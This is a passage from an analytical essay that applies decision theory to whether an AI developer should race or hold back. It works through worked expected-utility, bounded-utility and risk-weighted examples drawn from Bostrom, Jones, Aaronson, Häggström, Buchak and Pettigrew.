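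Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends a narrower version that applies only to rescues. Suppose a rescue boat is certain to reach an island with one person on it if it heads there, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching an island with four people. If nobody knows who is on which island, each of the five people has a 3 in 15 chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island is better for everyone, and it shouldn't matter who is actually where. The same reasoning works for any chance of reaching the large island, however small, provided enough people are on it.

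The rescue argument is a good argument for taking long odds to save people who will otherwise die. At most, about eight billion people are now in that position. The much larger numbers in arguments about AI come mostly from including people who might never exist, and the rescue argument does not cover them.

### Vast future populations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done most to bring very large numbers into decisions about technology. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom estimated, on assumptions Häggström calls conservative, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If future people count as much as those alive now, the expected loss from the same risk is 10 billion lives. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates assume that people settle other galaxies or that minds run on computers. On those estimates,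 even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives an expected loss of trillions of lives.

Häggström thinks calculations of the last kind are useless in practice. He has come to think that the case for acting doesn't need to appeal to future generations, because the possibility that AI might kill everyone alive within a few years is reason enough.

A developer that believes it is slightly safer than its rivals may be tempted to race. If racing lowered the chance of extinction by one part in a hundred million, and the future would otherwise hold 10¹⁶ people, racing would save 100 million lives in expectation. Almost any harm done to win would look small by comparison, including harm that ordinary moral rules forbid.

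But a large population multiplies losses as well as gains. In the two-outcome example, racing lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If acceleration added 5 points of risk instead of 2, racing would raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. If every catastrophe meant extinction, that would be an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives. Nobody can estimate the risk added by acceleration to within 3 points, so the developer can't tell whether racing would bring an enormous expected gain or an enormous expected loss.

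Kowalczyk describes the same difficulty for very small probabilities. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the true chance could be as low as 1 in 400 quadrillion or as high as 9 in 400 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Even a fanatic should then be unsure whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain. A developer's margin of error in estimating its own effect on extinction is far wider.

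The same estimates can also support waiting. Bostrom (2003) compared the loss from reaching a vast future late with the loss from never reaching it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically affect delays of only years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of it is 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who maximizes expected utility should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. By this reasoning, a 20-year slowdown in AI development would be well worth it if it reduced existential risk by that much.

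Delay has its own dangers, since something else may destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose, again for illustration, that other threats have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI. Waiting another year is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1%, when a year of work would remove only about 0.1 percentage points. Starting from a risk of 20%, this would take about 28 years. If the other threats were ten times as likely, waiting would stop being worthwhile at an AI risk of about 9%, after about eight years.

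A permanent delay would also lose the vast future. If the middling future is permanent, someone who counts future people fully might reasonably give it 50 on a scale where flourishing is 1,000,000. If people may still reach a flourishing future from it, it is worth roughly 1,000,000 times the chance that they do. Holding back then has the higher expected utility if that chance is above 62.5%.

### The Faust parameter

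In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

This figure reflects how much the answers are worth, though some readers mistook it for a forecast. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but also estimated a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

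In terms of expected utility, a Faust parameter of 2% means that if catastrophe is valued at 0 and a future with the answers at 100, a future without them is valued at 98. That is a high value for ordinary life. In the three-outcome example, the equivalent figure, the break-even chance of catastrophe when trading a middling future for a flourishing one, is 50%. It rises to 99.995% if flourishing is valued at 1,000,000.

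The risk worth accepting for answers should also fall as the answers arrive. One of Aaronson's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Once people have an answer like that, they don't need to take any more risk to get it.

Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the acceptable chance that AI development causes extinction, and warns against applying it to each release separately. If a 2% chance is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release has an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 82% after ten releases, falls below 50% at the 35th, and is about 13% after 100.

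The releases may not be independent. If the main danger were a single flaw common to all models, surviving the early releases would be some evidence that the later ones were safe. But later models are more capable and could be more dangerous. Häggström's point holds either way, because limiting the risk of one release does not limit the total. To keep the total over 35 equally risky releases to 2%, the risk of each would have to be less than 0.06%.

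This is an objection to using the rule one release at a time. A developer that maximizes expected utility should compare whole plans, counting the benefits of each release only once and allowing for the chance that an earlier release has already ended everything. It should also count its competitors' releases. Ten companies that each allow themselves a 2% risk can together expose everyone to a risk of about 18%.

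### How the answer depends on the inputs

Expected utility does not inherently favour racing. The table below keeps the probabilities from the three-outcome example and changes only the utilities, which are all illustrative.

| View of the outcomes | Utility of catastrophe, middling future and flourishing future | Race | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0, 50, 100 | **65** | 60 |
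| A middling future is fairly good | 0, 70, 100 | 71 | **74** |
| Only flourishing has vast value | 0, 50, 1,000,000 | **500,015** | 250,035 |
| A middling future has an 80% chance of leading to flourishing later | 0, 800,000, 1,000,000 | 740,000 | **810,000** |
| Catastrophe is vastly worse than anything else is good | −1,000,000, 50, 100 | −199,935 | **−49,940** |

Three of the five views favour holding back, but that count means little because anyone could add rows favouring either side. The last three rows involve very large stakes, which favour racing if the huge gap in value lies between a middling future and a flourishing one, and holding back if it lies between catastrophe and everything else.

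Changing the probabilities can also reverse the answer. If flourishing has a utility of 1,000,000 and a middling future 50, a slowdown with a 51% chance of flourishing and a 49% chance of catastrophe would have an expected utility of 510,000, higher than that of racing. A developer with those utilities should then support the slowdown, even though it would be more than twice as likely as racing to end in catastrophe.

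## Putting an upper limit on utility

A developer that gave a flourishing future a utility of 1,000,000 preferred a gamble with a 74% chance of catastrophe to a joint slowdown. It can avoid that choice and still maximize expected utility if it uses a scale on which each additional amount of good adds less utility.

### Diminishing utility and a true ceiling

Most people value extra money less the more they have. An extra $1,000 matters a great deal to someone who earns $10,000 a year and hardly at all to a millionaire. Economists often describe this with logarithmic utility, where every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but total utility has no limit, because enough doublings will reach any level.

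Bounded utility also diminishes, but it has a ceiling. A simple example is

u(v) = 1 − e^(−v/50),

where v is how good an outcome is, u is its utility and e is about 2.718. The numbers 0, 50 and 100 from the three-outcome example now serve as v. Catastrophe then has a utility of 0, a middling future 0.632 and a flourishing one 0.865. A future with a value of 1,000,000 has a utility of almost exactly 1, and no future has more. The 50 in the formula is illustrative and sets how quickly the curve flattens.

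With diminishing utility but no ceiling, a high enough value of flourishing can still justify the gamble. Suppose the developer uses the logarithmic curve ln(1 + v/50) and gives flourishing a value of 1,000,000. It now refuses the 74% gamble, which scores 2.57 against 2.96 for holding back. But it would accept the gamble if a flourishing future were about 10²¹ times as good as a middling one. Adding up lives across many galaxies can easily produce a ratio that large. A ceiling prevents this, provided the middling future's utility is a reasonable fraction of the ceiling.

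### The three-outcome example with a ceiling

The table below applies the bounded curve to the three-outcome example, with the same illustrative probabilities as before.

| Value of a flourishing future | Race | Hold back within a joint slowdown | Gamble with a 74% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.622 | **0.659** | 0.225 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.690 | **0.692** | 0.260 |

At the original values, the developer now holds back, whereas without the limit it raced because racing scored 65 and holding back scored 60. When flourishing is worth 1,000,000, racing and holding back score nearly the same, and the gamble scores far lower than either.

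The earlier threshold of 62.5 for the middling future, with flourishing at 100, is the same ratio on any scale where catastrophe is 0. If M is the utility of the middling future and F that of the flourishing one, racing gives 0.3M + 0.5F and holding back gives 0.7M + 0.25F, so holding back is better if M is more than 62.5% of F. M was originally 50% of F, and the bounded curve raises it to 73%. If flourishing is instead worth 1,000,000 before the curve is applied, M is 63.2% of F afterward, so holding back is better in both cases.

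A ceiling on utility does not always favour caution about AI development. If the ceiling is so low that middling and flourishing futures both come close to it, the developer will choose whichever option has the lowest chance of catastrophe. In the two-outcome example, that option was racing, which had an 18% chance of catastrophe, compared with 20% for holding back alone.

### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

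In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones calculates how much this choice of curve matters when AI makes people richer. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people run it, but each year of use adds a 1% chance of extinction. People should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth the lives it puts at risk. Jones measures the value of a year of life in multiples of a year's consumption. For the average American the multiple is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. Because growth is ten times the yearly risk, people should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

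The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra goods. With logarithmic utility it rises slowly, so people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists measure how sharply the utility curve bends with a risk-aversion coefficient, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Above 1, utility has an upper limit. At a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because growth would be only five times the risk, which is less than the starting multiple of 6.

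Jones's richer model has a single, immediate risk of extinction, followed by faster growth if people survive. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

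The column for infinite consumption shows how much a ceiling on utility can limit the risk worth taking. Houlden (2024), in a summary also titled *The AI Dilemma*, explains that if an average American's present life scores 6, the ceiling is 7 for a coefficient of 2 and 6.5 for a coefficient of 3. At a coefficient of 2, infinite consumption would therefore justify a risk of at most 1 in 7 if consumption would not otherwise grow. But ordinary growth of 2% a year will bring people part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which halves the figure to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

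Longer lives change the answer because they add years, each worth about as much as the last, rather than more goods to the same years. If a middling future means living as Americans do now and a flourishing one means infinite consumption, the middling future has 6/7, or 86%, of the flourishing one's utility, and by the test from the three-outcome example the developer should hold back. If people in the flourishing future also live twice as long, the figure falls to 43% before any discounting, and the developer should race.

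In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk, unless AI also lowers mortality. With infinite consumption, much less discounting and half the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, even at a coefficient of 3. This is partly because more people are alive at any time when they live longer, and the model adds up everyone's utility. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than these figures suggest.

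A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a forum discussion, complained that the result is close to a truism, because people whose utility is bounded will not give up much to reach wonderful futures or to avoid terrible ones. The upper limit does produce the result, but given the coefficient, its level follows from how much Americans will pay to reduce small risks of death. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the same utility curve holds for levels of wealth nobody has ever had.

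Catastrophe still matters when utility has an upper limit. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones assumes a coefficient of 2, no concern for future generations, and a 1% risk of extinction over ten years that spending could at most halve. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

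Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1%. In a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. A developer that slows down for safety also gives up income and delays benefits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much risk each month of delay removes, and Jones had to assume how much risk spending removes.

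### Waiting while people die

Nick Bostrom earlier argued for very long delays, giving full weight to everyone who might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive. Many of them would die during a long delay, since about 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

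The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have on average 40 more years to live. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

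(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That comparison leaves out the option of waiting until superintelligence is safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate of 2.5% a year. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than safety work would save. Bostrom then makes three changes, each added to the ones before. He discounts future years by 3% a year, makes life after superintelligence twice as good, and applies diminishing utility to the total amount of life a person gets. The table shows what Bostrom's formulas give if the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year.

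| Model | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life | 8 months | 19% |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 15% |
| With a better life afterwards | None | 20% |
| With diminishing utility | About 1 year | 18% |

With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait in the earlier illustration of delay was about 28 years, because the only drawback of waiting was that something else might destroy humanity. Here each ordinary death counts against waiting, and the loss of future generations doesn't count at all. This difference in whose lives count matters far more than any refinement in the table.

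Discounting future years has much the same effect as capping utility. At 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, so lengthening a life from 1,400 years to a million adds almost nothing. That rate would lower the 97% limit in the simplest model to about 44%.

By contrast, marginal utility in Bostrom's main model diminishes only mildly, and utility has no ceiling. He takes the curve from studies of how people value extra years of life, and its coefficient of 0.26 is not comparable with Jones's coefficients, which apply to consumption. He also tries a curve of the same bounded form as u(v) above and finds broadly similar results, because he sets the ceiling so high that a successful launch takes people less than a quarter of the way to it. In the three-outcome example, flourishing at a value of 100 is 86% of the way to that example's ceiling.

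In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not think this settles whether any particular policy is right, since nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. The models also do not show that any one developer should race, because they concern when the world should launch superintelligence. A developer can pause at the end only if it is far enough ahead of its rivals or they pause too.

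In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the paper's moral assumptions. He calls its restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as just the results of a calculation. He also objects that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore their preferences. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. And he thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition the paper never mentions.

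Bostrom has answered similar objections from other readers. He thinks counting only existing people may be part of a more plausible view, but he does not claim that it is the correct view, and his earlier papers explored the alternative. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. On consent, he replies that one can work out how a choice would affect people without deciding who should make it, just as a surgeon's analysis can inform a patient who has the final say.

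These replies defend the paper as an exploration of one moral view, but they do not make that view a good basis for a developer's decision. Bostrom notes that the chance of extinction in his models could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest model, it would then be right to kill 96% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, and anyone who cares at all about future generations would consider a 96% chance of killing everyone even worse.

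### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Jones and Bostrom both get large acceptable risks without relying on tiny probabilities. But the main philosophical reason for a ceiling is that it prevents fanaticism, though this has a drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) introduces the problem with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

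Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, or roughly fanatical, if it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough good above any certain good.
- It is timid if it sometimes lets one refuse a gain of any size, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the probability of getting anything.
- It is intransitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

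The proof resembles Wilkinson's series of trades. If a ranking is not timid, some increase in the prize always makes a slight fall in its probability worthwhile. If the ranking is also transitive, the gamble at the end of a long series of such trades must rank above the certain good at the start, so the ranking is reckless.

Someone who maximizes expected utility is timid exactly when their utility has an upper limit. Suppose the person in the story uses u(v) = 1 − e^(−v/50), with v measured in years. Their expected utility rises from 0.020 to 0.181, 0.863 and 0.997 over the first three swaps, then falls to 0.996 with the fourth, so they stop with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. That seems sensible, but they would also refuse a longer life, however long, if it meant giving up another 0.1% of that chance.

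### What a ceiling and a floor leave out

A developer with the same curve would also refuse to risk a small chance of catastrophe for a much better future. If it could be sure of a future with a value of 1,000, it would not accept even a 1-in-400-million risk of catastrophe to reach one with a value of 1,000,000. If value measures the number of people living good lives, the developer is treating a thousandfold increase in that number as hardly worth having. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit is more plausible for the years in one person's life than for the number of good lives, since the millionth person's life is worth as much to that person as the first person's is to the first.

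They also describe a stranger problem, which arises if a ceiling applies to all the good in the universe. The best action can then depend on events in remote places and times that nobody can affect, because those events determine how near the total already is to the ceiling. The curve used here avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every outcome shrinks all the gaps in utility by the same proportion, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But this works only because the curve has no lower limit. An outcome with a value of −500 has a utility of about −22,000, so a small chance of something much worse than extinction could outweigh everything else.

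A developer can also set a lower limit on utility by using the mirror image of the curve for values below zero, so that no outcome scores less than −1. It would then treat terrible futures as almost equally bad. Suppose one terrible future has a value of −1,000 and another, in which a thousand times as many people live in permanent misery, has a value of −1,000,000. Their utilities differ by about two billionths. The developer would trade the first future for a gamble that had a better than roughly 1-in-900-million chance of flourishing and otherwise led to the second. Beckstead and Thomas find lower limits especially hard to accept, because an additional year of suffering does not seem less bad when many have come before it.

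### Who chooses the ceiling

The result in the three-outcome example depends on the number 50 in the formula, which was chosen for convenience. If flourishing is worth 100, the developer should hold back when the number is below about 98 and race when it is above that. If flourishing is worth 1,000,000, raising the number from 50 to 52 changes the answer from holding back to racing. The case for refusing the 74% gamble depends much less on this choice, since it holds for any number up to about 3,500.

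A developer could base its ceiling on the gambles people would accept, as Jones does with what Americans pay for safety. People differ in how much risk they would take, though. Jones points out that the poor have more to gain from higher consumption and should be more willing than the rich to gamble for it. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have less to lose by an early launch. Most leaders of AI companies are neither poor nor ill, but they may be unusually willing to take risks. After finding that logarithmic utility justifies a 33% risk of extinction, Jones (2025) wonders in a set of slides whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk-averse.

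A developer could instead argue that value itself has a limit, so that beyond some point more happy lives add almost nothing. That is a moral claim about everyone's future, and a company has no special authority to decide it. If the only reason for a limit is to avoid fanatical conclusions, almost any limit will do, and the developer can pick one that lets it race. It should therefore choose the limit, or a range of limits, before it calculates which option wins, and let outsiders see the choice. One way to set the limit is to ask what chance of catastrophe people would accept to turn a middling future into a flourishing one. With the probabilities in the three-outcome example, anyone who would refuse a 37.5% risk of catastrophe for that improvement should hold back.

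## Giving extra weight to the worse outcomes

A ceiling on utility makes a developer more cautious by reducing the value of the best futures. Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, instead changes how much each probability counts, while keeping the utilities the same.

### The formula step by step

Suppose an option has three possible outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

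u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, because the developer is sure to do at least that well. It then goes through the other outcomes from worse to better, adding the gain in utility at each step multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r is the risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance counts as 64% and a 50% chance counts as 25%.

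With r(p) = p², racing in the three-outcome example scores

0 + 0.8² × 50 + 0.5² × 50 = 32 + 12.5 = 44.5,

and holding back within a joint slowdown scores

0 + 0.95² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 45.125 + 3.125 = 48.25.

The developer now holds back, although expected utility favoured racing by 65 to 60. One can also write the score as a weighted average of the utilities, with weights that differ from the probabilities:

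| | Catastrophe | Middling future | Flourishing future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: probability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Race: weight | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Hold back: probability | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Hold back: weight | 9.75% | 84% | 6.25% |

Another way to picture r(p) = p² is to draw two results at random from the same option and keep the worse one. The option's score is the average of the results kept over many such draws.

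The square is only one possible level of caution. If r(p) = p^k, a higher k means more caution, and holding back ranks higher once k is above about 1.6. An example from Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, helps show how cautious these values of k are. A birdwatcher enjoys every new species equally and can visit a reserve where she will see either 100 new species or none, with equal probability. If she maximizes expected utility, the trip is worth as much to her as seeing 50 new species for certain. That number falls to about 35 if k is 1.5, 33 if k is 1.6, and 25 if k is 2.

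### Vast stakes again

Giving extra weight to worse outcomes does not prevent fanaticism. If flourishing is worth 1,000,000, the gamble with a 74% chance of catastrophe scores 0.26² × 1,000,000 = 67,600, while holding back scores about 62,542, so the developer still prefers the gamble.

Under this rule, the gamble still wins if flourishing is worth more than about 8,200, compared with 3,500 under expected utility. Squaring turns a one-in-a-million chance into a weight of one in a trillion, but that weight is not zero, so a large enough good can make up for it.

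A developer can combine the extra weight with a ceiling. With the earlier bounded curve and r(p) = p², holding back scores 0.593, racing 0.497 and the gamble 0.068. But the developer then needs separate reasons for the ceiling and the extra weight, or it will count the same caution twice.

### When caution favours racing

Whether a cautious rule favors holding back depends on which option has the worst outcomes. Suppose some outcome is worse than extinction, such as a lasting tyranny under a rival. Such a tyranny is not a catastrophe as defined here, because some humans keep control. The numbers are again illustrative.

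| | Lasting tyranny (utility −50) | Catastrophe (0) | Middling future (50) | Flourishing future (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Hold back | 20% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

Expected utility favours holding back, by 52.5 to 45. With r(p) = p², racing scores

0 + 0.7² × 50 + 0.2² × 50 = 26.5,

and holding back scores

−50 + 0.8² × 50 + 0.75² × 50 + 0.5² × 50 = 22.625.

The developer races, even though racing makes a catastrophe six times as likely.

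This result is fragile. The same decision rule would favour holding back if the tyranny had a utility above about −39, or if racing left more than about a 4% chance of tyranny, with the 30% chance of catastrophe reduced by the same amount. A chance that small is plausible, since a developer that races may still lose, and its own victory could also end in tyranny. A developer that wants to race can make the decision rule favour racing by claiming that rule by a rival would be worse than death and assuming that racing is certain to prevent it, so outsiders should examine those two assumptions most closely.

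### Buchak's case for the rule

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that a person who knows how good and how likely each outcome is still has to decide how to pursue what they want. They can be prudent and make sure things don't go too badly, or venturesome and try for something excellent. Buchak sees no argument that either aim is always right.

In one of Buchak's examples, law school gives a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure at either is worth 0. Expected utility favours music by 1 to 0.99, but r(p) = p² favours law by about 0.98 to 0.1. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, particularly because the person has only one life. But it would be too cautious to choose law if success in music were 98% likely, and too bold to choose music if success were 0.1% likely.

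The best-known evidence for a rule of this kind comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents Allais's choices as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
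| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D, but no assignment of utilities makes both preferences fit expected utility. The first 89 tickets pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should make no difference to either choice. On the last eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so someone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

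Under Buchak's rule, the effect of a one-point fall in the chance of winning something depends on the starting probability. With r(p) = p², a fall from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by about 2 points, while a fall from 11% to 10% lowers it by only about 0.2. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* gives three possible responses to the Allais paradox. One can reject expected utility, as Buchak does, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes to remove the conflict, for instance by counting the regret of someone who passed up a guaranteed million.

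If catastrophe and a good future are the only possible outcomes, a developer with this risk function minds an extra percentage point of risk about ten times as much when the risk starts at zero as when catastrophe is already 89% likely. An expected utility maximizer minds it equally either way. Pessimists who adopt Buchak's rule may therefore become careless about adding to a danger they already think is high.

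### Independence and sequences of choices

Buchak's rule violates the independence axiom, so adding the same chance of the same outcome to both options can change which one scores higher. Suppose the three-outcome example also includes a 50% chance that another project will bring about a flourishing future whatever the developer does. With r(p) = p², racing now scores 68.6 and holding back 67.1. A developer following the rule would switch from holding back to racing, although nothing has changed in the cases where its choice matters.

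A defender can reply that the other project changes how good and bad results are spread across the option as a whole, and that a cautious person may care about this. The reply is less convincing when the developer makes its choices one after another. Suppose it will learn in a month whether the other project has succeeded, and need not decide until then. Today it would plan to race if the project fails. But if the project fails, the developer will be in the same position as in the original example and will want to hold back. Since it can foresee this, it would rather commit to racing today than wait for free and reliable news.

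Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, note that Buchak defends avoiding free information on the grounds that information can mislead, but they describe a case this defence doesn't cover. Two planets face the same gamble, a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. A chooser with r(p) = p² thinks extinction better than this gamble on either planet. If humanity waits before going extinct, it has an even chance of becoming able to stop the gamble on the other planet too. Yet the rule favours going extinct now, which scores −2, over waiting, which scores −15.5. By similar reasoning, the rule could count against pausing AI development even if the pause might give people a new way to prevent harm.

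Buchak holds that people should judge whole courses of action, not single choices. A developer that did this could make a plan today and keep to it, if it could bind itself. Critics answer that over a whole life most gambles average out, which leaves the rule little different from expected utility. In Buchak's own example, the choice is between a certain $4 and a coin toss for $10 or nothing. If utility is proportional to money and r(p) = p², one toss is worth only $2.50, but 100 tosses together are worth about $472, against $400 for taking the $4 every time. But averaging does not help with a gamble on extinction. Buchak notes that attitudes to risk matter most when a choice is made once and its outcomes differ greatly, and an AI race fits that description.

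Buchak's rule also raises a more practical problem for a developer. Expected utility allows a group of outcomes to be replaced with a single outcome of the same average value. Buchak's rule does not, because, as Mogensen explains, each outcome must specify everything the chooser cares about. Suppose that the middling future in the three-outcome example stands for two equally likely futures worth 25 and 75. The expected utilities stay at 65 for racing and 60 for holding back. But with r(p) = p², racing now scores 43.4 and holding back 42.1, so the developer goes back to racing. Holding back loses more from the split because it has a 70% chance of leading to the middling future. Any short table of outcomes leaves out differences like this, so a developer using the rule should check whether splitting the outcomes further changes the answer.

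The philosopher Rachael Briggs has also objected that the rule deprives people of a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Briggs and Pettigrew have both argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail.

### Choosing for other people

A developer that races gambles mostly with other people's lives. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), someone in that position might be free to use any rational attitude to risk, might have to use one particular attitude, or might have to defer to the people affected.

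Buchak combines the last two. If we know a person's attitude to risk, we should use it when choosing for them. If we don't, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, because then nobody can fairly complain that we took too great a risk with their life. Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk. Buchak admits not knowing why caution should have this special status, but thinks it fits how people judge such cases.

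Buchak applies the idea to climate policy. In a made-up example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise a life worth 500, while strict limits give them a 1% chance of the disaster and otherwise a life worth 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100 for strict limits. With the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, strict limits rank higher, at about −248 compared with −764. Nobody knows how cautious future people will be, so Buchak concludes that policies mainly affecting them should be very cautious.

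As a rough guide, Buchak suggests that a reasonable person can care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. By that standard, maximin, which depends only on the worst outcome, goes too far. Caring five times as much corresponds to a k of about 2.6. At that k, holding back scores 45.2 and racing 36.4 in the three-outcome example. In the tyranny example, racing scores 20.7 and holding back 10.2, so a developer that defaults to caution on everyone's behalf still has to work out which option is the cautious one.

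### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

The tyranny example assumed that some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew takes this idea much further in an argument addressed to longtermists, who think the most urgent global priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make it a good one. He models four possible futures and measures their utility in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

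| Future | Utility | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to one that works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises the chance by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Under expected utility, preventing extinction is worth about a billion happy years. But for someone who gives extra weight to worse outcomes, using r(p) = p^k with k above 1.5, the best choice is to give to the charity that hastens extinction.

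When k is 1.5, the long happy future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the long miserable one about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much despite being 100 times less likely, which is why the cautious donor wants less of both.

Pettigrew finds that this conclusion holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, but is more sensitive to other assumptions. With k at 1.5, it fails if art, knowledge and other goods make the long happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable as the model assumes. It can also fail if the charities improve the future as well as changing the chance of extinction.

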